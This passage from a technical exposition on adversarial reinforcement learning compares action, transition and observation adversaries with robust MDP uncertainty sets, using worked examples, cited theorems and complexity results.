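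| Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in | 1 | The process ends |
| Idle | 0 | The process continues |
| Work | 0.5 | The process continues |

The agent does best by working. The adversary does the most damage by cashing in, which gives the agent a reward of 1 but ends the process. The value therefore satisfies

V = 0.9 (0.5 + 0.9V) + 0.1 × 1,

which gives V = 0.55/0.19 = 2.895. If nature chooses the reward and the transition separately, it takes the reward of 0 from idling and the ending from cashing in. The last term disappears, and V = 0.45/0.19 = 2.368.

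The separate version allows every combination that the adversary could produce and some others, so its value is never too high. The error per step is at most α times the difference between the largest and smallest rewards. Over the whole run, the error is at most that amount divided by 1−γ, which in this example is 1.

With separate choices, the rewriting can change the best policy as well as lower the value. For example, we can add a fourth action, "leave", which earns 0 and moves the process to a refuge that pays 0.32 per step whatever the agent or adversary does. The refuge is worth 3.2, so leaving is worth 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88. In the true PR-MDP, working is better, at 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.895 = 3.105. In the separate version, the live state is worth less, and leaving becomes the best action. Against the real adversary, an agent that leaves earns 0.9 × 2.88 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.692, while one that works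 earns 2.895.

As with observation adversaries, the remedy is an uncertainty set of pairs, each with a row and its reward. Grand-Clément shows that the main results for s-rectangular robust MDPs carry over to such pairs if the set of expected rewards and rows is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. This condition can fail when the rewards and transitions are both uncertain. Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general when the reward may depend on the next state. The PR-MDP avoids this problem because the adversary can mix its actions. A mixture of two actions gives the same mixture of their expected rewards and of their rows, so the set of pairs is convex.

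### Whether the adversary moves second

The adversary's information has no effect in a PR-MDP, but for other action adversaries it can change both the value and the best policy.

The first adversary sees the agent's action a in state s and may replace it with any action b from an allowed set. In the corresponding uncertainty set, the transition row at (s,a) can be any P(·|s,b) with b in the allowed set, paired with the reward R(s,b). The adversary can choose b separately for each action, so the set is (s,a)-rectangular, and it does not depend on the agent's policy.

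Grand-Clément describes robust MDPs of this kind as turn-based games. In state s, the agent chooses an action a. The game then moves to an intermediate position (s,a), where the adversary chooses the row that determines the next state. One step of the original process now takes two moves, so the discount factor per move is √γ, for the same reason that it was γ^(1/4) in the meta-MDP.

In such a game, each player sees all of the opponent's past moves and the adversary may choose a different row at every visit, neither of which a robust MDP allows. These differences don't affect the result, because both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and depend only on the current position. The efficient defences that McMahan and colleagues find when observation attacks are excluded rely on the same alternation of moves.

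The order of moves differs in the NR-MDP, where the adversary chooses b from the state alone, without seeing which action the agent has drawn, and the environment executes the blend (1−α)a + αb. One choice of b fixes the row P(·|s,(1−α)a + αb) and the reward R(s,(1−α)a + αb) for every action a at once. By the same argument as for the PR-MDP, every policy has the same worst-case value in the NR-MDP and in the corresponding robust MDP, but here the uncertainty set is s-rectangular and the ties between the rows matter. Grand-Clément relates s-rectangular sets to concurrent games, in which both players choose at the same moment and, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player may do better by randomizing.

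Tessler and colleagues prove this with an example that has a single state. The agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1, the adversary chooses b from the same range, and the reward is the square of the blend. Without an adversary the agent would choose 1 or −1 and earn 1 per step. With α = 0.1, the results are as follows:

- If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1. The blend is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64.
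- If the agent chooses 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, any b pushes the blend towards zero on one side of the coin and away from zero on the other. The expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², so the adversary can do no better than b = 0, and the agent earns 0.81.
- By choosing b = 0, the adversary can always hold the agent to (0.9a)², which is at most 0.81. No policy can beat the coin.

With γ = 0.9, the coin-toss policy has a discounted return of 8.1, and the best deterministic policy has 6.4. If the adversary could see the outcome of the toss, it would always push the other way, and the coin-toss policy would also return 6.4. Seeing the agent's action therefore lets the adversary lower the return by 1.7.

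The same kind of game arises in the machine when an adversary can cross the wires before the operator presses a button. Suppose the adversary can cross them with any probability p, chosen separately for each mode. Setting p = 1 defeats the matching policy, but no choice of p changes the value of the coin. No other policy does better than the coin, because the adversary can exploit any preference for one button. Randomising helps only if p can exceed 1/2. If p is at most 0.1, the correct button is still the better choice in each mode, and the matching policy is worth 5.263.

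Grand-Clément also shows that in each state of an s-rectangular problem, some optimal policy mixes at most d + 1 actions, where d is the dimension of nature's set for that state. The crossed wires depend on a single number, so d = 1 and mixing two buttons is enough.

If nature has to choose one b for each state and keep it for the whole run, the resulting set may not be convex. Grand-Clément shows that in such cases a policy that remembers the past can do better than any policy based on the current state alone. Letting nature mix its choices of b makes the set convex and removes this advantage. The mixing does not change the worst-case value of a policy based on the current state.

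Whether to model a physical disturbance as moving first or second depends on its cause. Friction always opposes the motion that the motor produces, so it behaves like an adversary who has seen the action, whereas a steady wind does not respond to the motor. Tessler and colleagues use deterministic policies for both the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP in their experiments with simulated robots, and they acknowledge that this can be suboptimal for the NR-MDP.

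### Which kernel sets come from an action adversary

Every PR-MDP is a robust MDP, but most robust MDPs do not come from a PR-MDP. Under an untied PR-MDP with strength α, each row has the form

P̃(·|s,a) = (1−α) P(·|s,a) + α q,

where q is a mixture of the rows P(·|s,b) that the actions in state s can produce. In geometric terms, q lies in the convex hull of those rows. To test whether a given kernel belongs to the set, one can subtract (1−α)P(·|s,a) from each of its rows, divide the remainder by α, and check whether the result is such a mixture.

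If safe presses in mode x fail with probability 0.1, the row at (x,a) is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). With α = 0.1 the remainder is (0, 0, 1), which is the row of button b, so the kernel passes the test. If instead a worn gear makes the machine drift towards mode y and the row is (0.45, 0.55, 0), the remainder is (0, 1, 0). No mixture of a and b leads from x to y with certainty, so this kernel fails.

A contamination set drops the restriction on q. With probability α, nature may send the process to any state at all. If the reward depends only on the state, the best worst-case values under the two models satisfy almost the same equation:

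- PR-MDP: V(s) = R(s) + γ(1−α) max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') + γα min_b Σ_s' P(s'|s,b) V(s')
- Contamination: V(s) = R(s) + γ(1−α) max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') + γα min_s' V(s')

They differ only in the last term, where the PR-MDP adversary needs an action to reach a bad state and nature does not. In the machine, the wrong button leads straight to F, the worst state, so the two last terms are equal. With 10% contamination, the matching policy again has value 5.263. Every other policy also has the same value under both models, even though the contamination set contains the drifting machine and the PR-MDP set does not. Two sets can give identical values if they share the kernels that lower the value most.

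The two values agree because pressing the wrong button makes the machine fail. If the manufacturer fits an interlock that makes both buttons safe in both modes, the PR-MDP adversary can do no harm, and the value is 10 for any α. Under 10% contamination the machine still fails one time in ten, and its value remains 5.263. A worst-case value of 10 against action attacks therefore doesn't protect the owner against a bearing that fails whichever button the operator presses. When rewards depend only on the state, a guarantee against contamination does carry over to action attacks, because the contamination set then contains everything the PR-MDP adversary can do.

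Another common uncertainty set contains every row within total variation distance 0.1 of the estimated one, meaning that the two rows' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.1. This set is larger again. Contamination scales down all the original probabilities by the same factor, while a total variation set lets nature take probability from the best next state only. For the policy "always a", starting in x, nature moves 0.1 from x to F and leaves the probability of y alone. The value is then 2.266, compared with 2.361 under contamination or the PR-MDP. For the matching policy, x and y are worth the same, so it doesn't matter which one loses probability, and all three models give 5.263.

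Control theorists make a related distinction between matched and unmatched disturbances. A matched disturbance enters the system through the same channel as the control input, so the controller could in principle cancel it if it knew the disturbance. An unmatched disturbance has an effect that the input cannot immediately reproduce. Suppose a cart on a rail has a state consisting of its position and velocity, and a motor that applies a force between −1 and 1. A gust along the rail is matched because it changes the velocity just as the motor does. If someone moves the cart a short distance along the rail, its position changes at once while its velocity stays the same. No force can do this within one short time step, so the disturbance is unmatched and an action adversary cannot represent it.

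The adversary may be unable to produce even a matched disturbance, because its action has to be one that the agent could have taken. The NR-MDP's blend equals a + α(b − a), so it adds a disturbance of α(b − a). With α = 0.1, this disturbance lies between −0.2 and 0 when the motor pushes forwards at full force, and between 0 and 0.2 when it pushes backwards at full force. A steady headwind of −0.1 is within range when the motor pushes forwards or is off, but not when it pushes backwards.

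The same limit applies to uncertainty about mass. Tessler and colleagues suggest the NR-MDP for robots that may be heavier or lighter than expected, and point out that extra weight acts like an opposing force. Without friction, a cart that is 25% heavier accelerates at 0.8 times the expected rate. The adversary can reproduce this for any force a by choosing b = −a, since 0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a. If the policy is deterministic and the reward does not depend on the force, the policy's worst-case value in the NR-MDP is therefore a lower bound on its value on the heavier cart. The NR-MDP gives no such bound for a lighter cart, which at full force accelerates faster than the expected cart can under any blend of two permitted forces.

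Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They regard it as an advantage that the user has to supply only α, or perhaps a different α for each state, instead of a full uncertainty set. They add that, because of this simplicity, the method cannot handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

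## The case for separation: observation adversaries produce sets that move with the policy

No single set of transition kernels reproduces an observation adversary for every policy, because a false reading affects transitions only through the operator's response. If the operator changes policy, the same false readings cause different transitions.

Suppose again that the indicator can show either mode, whatever the true mode is. The table lists the transitions the adversary can cause in each mode. "Safe" means that the machine keeps running, and "failure" means that it goes to F.

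| Policy | Possible in mode x | Possible in mode y | Worst-case value at x | Worst-case value at y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Safe or failure | Safe or failure | 1 | 1 |
| Always a | Safe only | Failure only | 2.636 | 1 |
| Always b | Failure only | Safe only | 1 | 2.636 |
| Mismatching | Safe or failure | Safe or failure | 1 | 1 |

If rewards stay as they are, a reduction in the strictest sense is impossible, because no single set of kernels can reproduce even the first two rows. The matching policy is worth 1 from x only if a leads from x to F with certainty, since a machine that survives the first press earns more. The set must therefore contain a kernel in which a always fails in x, or kernels arbitrarily close to one. Under that kernel "always a" also breaks the machine on the first press, so its worst-case value over the set is 1 from x instead of 2.636. The argument doesn't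 assume that the set is rectangular, so tying nature's choices together would not help.

### The smallest set that covers every policy

A designer might accept values that are too low, as long as they are never too high. The uncertainty set must then contain, for every policy and every permitted ν, a kernel that produces the same transitions as the attacked policy. The smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that meets this condition is very large.

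Take a state s for which B(s) contains some other state ŝ, and any two actions a₁ and a₂. Some deterministic policy takes a₁ in s and a₂ in ŝ. If the adversary shows ŝ when the true state is s, the agent takes a₂, and the next state has distribution P(·|s,a₂). In the robust MDP, the agent sees s correctly and takes a₁. For the robust MDP to give the same next-state distribution, its uncertainty set must allow the row at (s,a₁) to equal P(·|s,a₂). Since a₁ and a₂ were arbitrary, the set must allow the row of every action in s to equal P(·|s,a′) for any other action a′.

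Deterministic policies need nothing more. Where B(s) contains only s, the original rows suffice. Randomised policies also require mixtures of the rows, but these do not change any worst-case value, because an average is never lower than the smallest value averaged. As in the earlier constructions, each row needs its own reward.

If B(s) has a second member, the agent's choice in s then makes no difference, because nature picks whichever action's row is worst. The same happens in a PR-MDP with α = 1, where the adversary has complete control. If every state is like this, every policy gets the value of the worst policy in the original MDP, which is 1 for the machine, and the set cannot be used to tell a good policy from a bad one.

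Ties between the rows do not help here either. Suppose the operator tosses a coin when the indicator shows x and presses b when it shows y. In mode x, the adversary shows y and the machine breaks, so this policy has value 1 from x. In a robust MDP, the operator would see x and toss the coin, so the machine can fail with certainty only if both buttons fail. Any set that never overstates a policy's value must therefore allow both buttons to fail in x, which gives every policy value 1 from x. The mirror-image policy proves the same for y.

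Shrinking the set causes the opposite problem. Suppose nature may choose any row within total variation distance σ of the original. For every σ below 1, in the worst case the right button still works sometimes and the wrong one never does, so the matching policy is optimal in the robust MDP. At σ = 0.1 its robust value is 5.263, but it is worth only 1 against the observation adversary. At σ = 1 nature can make every button fail, so all policies are again worth 1.

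Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, prove a similar result for a different kind of uncertainty. They study a hidden factor that influences several parts of the state at once, as human activity affects both when traffic is heavy and how dense it is. They show that in some problems with T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a robust MDP with total variation sets of any radius yields a policy that earns at least T/8 less, in the worst case, than one designed for the hidden factor. They say the designer must choose between too much caution and too little robustness.

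How much a covering set loses depends on B. If the indicator can misreport only mode y, the smallest covering set leaves the rows in x unchanged. Under this set, the matching policy's worst-case values are 2.636 from x and 1 from y, which equal its true worst-case values.

### What the operator can actually achieve

When the adversary can misreport both modes, every policy is worth 1 under the covering set, but an operator can do better against the real adversary. Suppose the machine starts in x or y with equal probability. Tossing a coin is then worth 1.818. "Always a" is worth 2.636 from x and 1 from y, which also averages 1.818, and "always b" has the same average.

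No policy does better, even one that remembers every past reading, press and reward. To see this, let the adversary always show x. The reading then carries no information about the mode. Rewards carry none either, because both running modes pay 1. After each safe press the machine picks its next mode at random, so what happened earlier is no guide to the current mode. Whichever button the operator presses, it is the right one with probability 1/2, and the value is

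1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.818.

Every policy earns exactly this amount when the indicator is stuck, so no policy can guarantee more against an adversary that can imitate a stuck indicator.

Memory is useless here only because the mode is random. If a safe press always switched the machine to the other mode, an operator who survived the first press would know the mode and could alternate between the buttons forever without looking at the indicator. This strategy has value 1 + 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 5.5 from a uniform start. A policy based on the current reading alone cannot alternate when the indicator is stuck, and can still guarantee at most 1.818.

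Sun and Zheng use this kind of inference in their defence. Their agent keeps a set of states the process could be in. After each action, it works out which states the process could have reached from that set and discards those the adversary could not have disguised as the new reading. In the alternating machine, the set starts as {x, y}. After a safe press of a, it contains only y, provided the indicator always reports a failure correctly. In the original machine, it remains {x, y} forever.

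### No policy is best from every starting state

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues show that an SA-MDP may not. In some SA-MDPs, there is a randomised policy that no deterministic policy matches in every state (Theorem 3). There are also SA-MDPs in which no policy that depends only on the current reading, randomised or not, is best in every state (Theorem 4).

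One example proves both. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, "stay" and "move", where moving leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can show any state in place of any other, and γ = 0.99. The worst-case values are as follows:

| Policy | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
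| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Fair coin between the two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an adversary, the first policy is the best one and earns 100 from every state. With an adversary it earns nothing, because in each state the adversary can trigger the wrong action with a false reading. The same is true of every other deterministic policy that uses both actions. This leaves "always stay", which is worse than the coin in S1, and "always move", which is worse than the coin everywhere. So no deterministic policy is at least as good as the coin in all three states, which proves Theorem 3.

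Theorem 4 holds because no policy is best from every state. A policy that was would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as "always stay" does, and it could do so only by staying at every step. If it moved with any positive probability on reading S1, the adversary would show it S1 in S2 and S3 and lower their values. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from S1, where the coin-flip policy earns 50.

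The same results hold for the machine, with simpler numbers. Against the observation adversary, the values from starting modes x and y are (2.636, 1) for "always a", (1, 2.636) for "always b", (1.818, 1.818) for the coin and (1, 1) for the other two deterministic policies. The coin beats "always a" in y and "always b" in x, so no deterministic policy matches it in both modes. No policy is best in both modes, because that would take 2.636 in each, a total of 5.273, and the stuck indicator limits every policy to an average of 1.818, a total of 3.636. An operator who presses a with probability p, whatever the reading, gets 1 + 1.636p from x and 2.636 − 1.636p from y, so changing p raises one value by as much as it lowers the other.

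Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy with memory could be best in every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, return to the three-state example and prove that none can. An agent with memory can earn 100 from S1 by moving once and then staying forever, and 100 from S2 by staying from the start. But if the adversary shows the same reading in both states, the agent has no history at the first step to tell them apart, so it cannot move in S1 and stay in S2.

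### Why one reading has to serve several states

In an ordinary MDP, the action probabilities π(·|x) appear only in the Bellman equation for x, so the agent can improve its behaviour in x without changing what it does in other states. With an observation adversary, π(·|x) governs the agent's behaviour in every state that the adversary can make look like x. The best action in one of these states may be the worst in another, in which case the agent has to trade off their values.

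The trouble comes from readings that make different states look alike, and a false reading need not do this. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extend the SA-MDP to several agents, each with its own observation adversary. They show that if the adversaries' policies are fixed and map states to readings one-to-one, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov game, the standard model of several agents who all see the true state. In the machine example, an operator who knows that the indicator always shows the wrong mode can reverse the reading and earn 10, but an operator whose indicator is stuck on x can earn at most 1.818, even though that indicator is right half the time.

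Han and colleagues find that with several agents, too, there may be no policy that is best in every state. They propose judging policies by their worst-case expected value over a given distribution of starting states, and prove that a best policy in this sense exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a single agent with memory. They also show that the policies with the best worst-case value are exactly those that belong to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The best policy can depend on the starting distribution. If the machine starts in x with probability 0.8, "always a" is worth 0.8 × 2.636 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.309, and the coin is worth 1.818.

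This dependence separates observation adversaries from rectangular robust MDPs, although some non-rectangular ones share it. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a six-state example where the only optimal policy from one starting state uses memory and the only optimal policy from another does not. The covering argument is therefore the stronger evidence for separation, since it applies to both rectangular and non-rectangular sets.

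Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, also limit the scope of Theorem 4. They allow the adversary to show only states that have the same best action as the true one. The policy that is best without an adversary is then also best in every state with one. They argue that most practical tasks come close to this condition. The machine does not meet it, since x and y require different buttons.

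Even under this condition, training may not find the policy. Li and colleagues trained one policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without an adversary and another against one. The first earned a reward of 3,081 without an attack and 79 under the worst of six attacks, while the second earned 2,101 and 1,001. They attribute the difference to the adversary adding many points to the training objective where gradient methods get stuck at a low reward.

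The covering set remains useless under their condition because it has to allow for policies that act differently in s and ŝ for no good reason. If we considered only policies that respond identically to every reading in B(s), the original kernel alone would cover the adversary. Requiring nearly identical responses instead leads to the intermediate view.

### The defender's game

Because the victim cannot see the true state, finding a good policy is a game in which the attacker has more information. McMahan and colleagues build this game from their meta-MDP by adding a fifth sub-step, in which the victim chooses an action after seeing only the reading, while the attacker sees everything. The result is a partially observable turn-based game with discount factor γ^(1/5), since each original step now takes five sub-steps. The victim commits to a policy first, and the attacker then picks the best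 response to it. If the attacker is purely hostile, any Nash equilibrium of the game gives an optimal defence, which in general depends on the history of readings.

Kaplowitz and colleagues rewrite the game so they can use an existing algorithm for games with simultaneous moves where only one player sees the state. They split each step into two halves. In the first, the adversary chooses the reading and the agent makes a dummy move. In the second, the agent acts on the reading and the adversary makes a dummy move. They use a discount factor of √γ and divide the rewards by √γ, which leaves the total discounted reward unchanged. Their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium for a given starting distribution, and they tested it on games as large as the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

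If the attack is fixed and known, the defender no longer faces a game. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, write out the resulting partially observable MDP. The agent keeps a belief b(s), the probability that it assigns to each true state. After taking action a and receiving the reading o, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

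b'(s') ∝ P_ν(o|s') Σ_s P(s'|s,a) b(s),

where P_ν(o|s') is the probability that the attack shows o in state s', and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the indicator shows the wrong mode 20% of the time. After a safe press, the operator considers x and y equally likely. A reading of x raises the probability of x to 0.8, so the operator presses a and survives with probability 0.8. The value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.571. If the indicator is wrong 80% of the time, reversing the reading gives the same value. An operator who knows the error rate does worst at 50%, where the value falls to 1.818.

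Planning for one known attack is risky, however. An operator who expects the indicator to be wrong 20% of the time will follow it. If the attacker then always shows the wrong mode, the value falls to 1. McMahan and colleagues warn that attackers could lie about their methods to provoke such a policy. They therefore define the defence by its worst case.

Belaire and colleagues object that planning for the worst case assumes an attacker is always present, which lowers the reward when there is none. When the indicator is correct, the operator who tosses a coin still earns only 1.818, while the matching policy earns 10. Belaire and colleagues instead train the agent to earn a high reward when there is no attack while limiting how much it would lose if its readings were false.

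Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem. On the grid where McMahan and colleagues compared attacks, their defence takes a path between the two regions open to the attacker and still earns 3, the same as it would without an attack.

### How hard it is to compute a defence

McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a defence against observation attacks within any given ε of the best is NP-hard, even if both sides may use only policies without memory. When there are no observation attacks, their method finds an optimal stationary defence in polynomial time, provided that the true state is visible, the attacker is purely hostile and there are finitely many possible rewards. They prove a similar result for attackers with goals of their own in processes with a fixed number of steps. The attacker sees the victim's action before responding, so the victim gains nothing by randomising and can find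 its defence by working backwards from the last step, trying each action in turn.

Finding the best defence is hard even when the underlying process is fully observable, although the framework also allows partially observable ones. The proof starts from a partially observable MDP in which each state s produces a fixed observation o(s). Any partially observable MDP can be put in this form without growing too much. The proof then makes the underlying process fully observable, which leaves an ordinary MDP that is easy to solve, and lets B(s) contain only o(s). Finding the best defence is now the same as solving the original partially observable problem, which is NP-hard.

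The adversary in this proof can show only one reading in each state, so the difficulty comes from having to act well on readings that merge several states, not from having to outwit an opponent. The construction is also unusual in forbidding the adversary to show the true state, which Han and colleagues, for instance, always allow.

The hardness doesn't depend on this detail. Let o(s) be one chosen representative of all the states that produce the same observation as s, and let B(s) contain both s and o(s). An agent that replaces each reading with its representative does exactly as well as in the partially observable problem. No agent can guarantee more, because the adversary may always show o(s). The two problems therefore still have the same best value.

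Rectangular robust MDPs are easier, and several papers show how much easier. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) studies uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies sets that limit how far each single probability may move. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) also allows uncertain rewards. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the size of the problem, not on how many digits its numbers have.

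| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Best observation attack on a fixed policy | Polynomial (McMahan and colleagues) |
| Best defence against observation attacks | NP-hard, even approximately (McMahan and colleagues) |
| Value of a fixed deterministic policy, (s,a)-rectangular set | Polynomial (Suilen and Pérez) |
| Best policy, (s,a)-rectangular set, fixed discount factor | Polynomial (Suilen and Pérez), by a single linear program (Zhong and Ye) |
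| The same, with limits on each single probability | Strongly polynomial (Asadi and colleagues) |
| Whether some policy reaches a given value, (s,a)-rectangular set, any discount factor | In NP, and at least as hard as parity games (Suilen and Pérez) |
| The same, s-rectangular set | In PSPACE (Suilen and Pérez) |

The last two rows contain upper bounds on complexity. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Membership in either class does not imply that the problem is hard. Parity games, a type of two-player game on a graph, had no known polynomial algorithm when Suilen and Pérez wrote.

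The problem of defending against an adversary who replaces actions includes turn-based games, as do the sets that Asadi and colleagues study. The polynomial result of McMahan and colleagues for action attacks should therefore also be read with the discount factor held fixed.

Computation can still be hard when the uncertainty set is rectangular. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, studies sets that measure the distance between rows by the L_p norm, where p determines how much weight large differences get. The paper extends the strongly polynomial result to p = 1, but proves hardness results for evaluating a fixed policy at other whole-number values of p. In such cases, evaluating a policy against an uncertain kernel can be harder than evaluating it against false observations.

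### Attack and evaluation remain ordinary MDPs

Supporters of a single framework can reply that the attacker's problem is still an ordinary MDP for any fixed policy. A designer can therefore compute the worst-case value of any candidate policy exactly, and only choosing the best candidate is NP-hard.

This suggests a training method that uses only ordinary MDPs. The designer finds the worst adversary for the current policy, then the best policy against that adversary, and repeats. Sun and Zheng describe an existing method that alternates in this way, and say it can produce more robust policies but is very inefficient in large environments.

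Alternating between exact solutions for the operator and the adversary can also fail to converge, as the machine example shows. Suppose the operator starts with the matching policy. The adversary responds by always showing the wrong mode, which reduces the value to 1. The operator's best response is to reverse every reading, which restores the value to 10. The adversary then shows the true mode, so reversing the readings breaks the machine, and the operator returns to the matching policy. These four moves repeat forever.

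When the adversary acted on the operator's presses in a PR-MDP, the same kind of alternation stopped after two rounds. Here, for a uniform start, an operator who tosses a coin and an indicator stuck on one mode form a stable pair, but the two sides never reach it by responding to each other's last move.

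## The intermediate view: for smooth policies the three agree up to a bound

If a policy responds nearly identically to every reading in B(s), a false reading changes the action only a little, and the changed action changes the next state only a little. An action or transition adversary with a small range can therefore do everything the observation adversary can, so the policy's worst-case value against either one is a lower bound on its value against false readings. The values need not be equal, so this is an inclusion rather than a reduction.

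### From a false reading to a shifted next state

Let π be a deterministic policy whose action is a number or a vector, such as a motor force. It has Lipschitz constant L if the action changes by at most L times the change in the state. Let the next state be f(s,a) plus random noise, where f changes by at most M per unit of action, and let the reward depend only on the state. Then:

- A reading that is off by at most ε changes the action by at most Lε.
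- An action that is off by at most Lε changes the next state by at most MLε.

Now compare an observation adversary with range ε, an action adversary that can add any disturbance up to Lε, and a transition adversary that can shift the next state by up to MLε. The policy's worst-case values against them satisfy

W_obs(π) ≥ W_act(π) ≥ W_next(π).

In the example of the cart on a rail, the controller pushes the cart back towards the centre with 2 units of force per metre, up to a maximum of 1, and one unit of force changes the velocity by 0.1 metres per second in a time step. This gives L = 2 and M = 0.1. If the position sensor is off by up to 0.05 metres, the force is off by up to 0.1 and the next velocity by up to 0.01 metres per second.

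Neither inequality holds in reverse. An observation adversary can trigger only forces that the controller applies at some nearby position. When the cart is 0.8 metres from the centre, the controller pushes with full force for every reading between 0.75 and 0.85, so false readings in that range don't change the force. The action adversary can still reduce the force by 0.1. A transition adversary can also cause unmatched disturbances, such as a sudden change in the cart's position. A controller may therefore withstand every sensor error up to 0.05 metres and still fail when someone nudges the cart.

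The action adversary in this chain adds a disturbance, but the blend in an NR-MDP cannot always produce the same effect. At 0.45 metres the controller applies a force of 0.9, and a reading of 0.5 raises it to 1. Blending 0.9 with another permitted force gives 1 only if α = 1.

The three worst-case values are close together if the policy's value function is also smooth. Suppose V_π changes by at most K per unit of change in the state. A shift of MLε then lowers the value by at most γKMLε per step, and by at most γKMLε/(1−γ) over the whole run. For the cart, with γ = 0.9 and K = 5, all three values therefore lie within 0.45 of the value without an adversary. The bound is useless where a small shift decides between success and failure, as at the end of the rail, because K is then very large or infinite.

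Chen and colleagues prove a version of the chain for randomised policies and random transitions. They bound the total variation distance between the states that the policy visits with and without false readings by γ L_P L_π r/(2(1−γ)), where L_π and L_P are the constants of the policy and the dynamics and r is the largest error in any one measurement. With γ = 0.99, this bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, unless L_P L_π r is below about 0.02. They acknowledge that continuous control tasks often violate the assumption on the dynamics. A deterministic simulator always violates it if the action affects the next state, because any two different next states are at the maximum distance under their measure, however close the states are.

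### The constant belongs to the trained policy

The size of the covering set depends on L, which depends on the policy. A designer can fix L before the search and consider only policies whose constant is at most L. One set of kernels, with shifts of up to MLε, then covers the observation adversary for all of these policies. This avoids the problem that made the covering set for all policies useless, but it excludes policies that need to react sharply.

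A guarantee for an existing policy requires a value of L that bounds the policy's slope everywhere. Testing many pairs of nearby states isn't enough to establish L, because the steepest slope found in the tests may be smaller than the policy's maximum slope.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, compute such a bound from the network's weights. For each layer they take the smaller of two upper bounds on how much the layer can stretch its input, and they multiply the results across layers. They prove that pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, can never raise this product. They also warn that further training can enlarge the weights and therefore the product, so a certificate computed before the last training step doesn't apply to the final policy.

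Pruning can lower the bound while raising the true constant. For example, a single layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches inputs by a factor of at most 1.414, and its bound is 2. Setting the −1 to zero lowers the bound to 1.732 but raises the true factor to 1.618. The certificate improves although the layer becomes more sensitive, so the paper's title is true only of the certificate.

Another approach is to build the Lipschitz limit into the network. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) reports that policies with smaller Lipschitz bounds were significantly more robust to disturbances, random noise and targeted attacks. Networks with less conservative bounds also gave finer control over the trade-off between robustness and performance than the usual method, which limits each layer separately.

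### When a false reading fits inside a PR-MDP

With only two buttons there are no small changes of action, but an operator who randomises can still respond smoothly by changing the button probabilities only a little from one reading to another. The question is then whether a PR-MDP, in which the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α, can reproduce the effects of the false readings.

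It does if some distribution β over actions satisfies

π(a|ŝ) = (1−α) π(a|s) + α β(a) for every action a.

Since β(a) cannot be negative, π(a|ŝ) must be at least (1−α)π(a|s). Conversely, if this holds for every action, solving the equation for β gives a proper probability distribution. The condition is therefore exact:

α ≥ 1 − min_a π(a|ŝ)/π(a|s),

where the minimum runs over the actions that the policy takes with positive probability in s.

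The total variation distance between the two distributions is only a lower bound on this α. Suppose the operator presses a with probability 0.9 when the indicator shows x and 0.8 when it shows y, and otherwise presses b. In mode x, a false reading changes the probabilities of a and b from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2). The smallest ratio of new to old probability is 0.8/0.9, so α must be at least 0.111. In mode y, a false reading changes (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1). The smallest ratio is 0.1/0.2, so α must be at least 0.5, although the distance is 0.1 in both modes. If the operator presses b with probability 0.001 on the true reading and never on the false one, the distance is 0.001 but α must be 1.

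| Adversary against this operator | Value at x | Value at y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.604 | 1.356 |
| False readings | 2.210 | 1.151 |
| PR-MDP with α = 0.111 in x and 0.5 in y | 2.210 | 1.151 |
| PR-MDP with α = 0.5 in both modes | 1.538 | 1.120 |

With a separate α for each mode, the PR-MDP matches the observation adversary exactly, because the required replacement action is always the wrong button. A single α has to be set for the worse mode, so the PR-MDP understates the value at x by about 0.67.

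A designer can't just solve the PR-MDP and use the resulting policy against false readings. A PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and a deterministic policy that takes different actions on two neighbouring readings has a smallest ratio of zero, so it needs α = 1. The designer has to impose the ratio condition on the policy from the start of the search.

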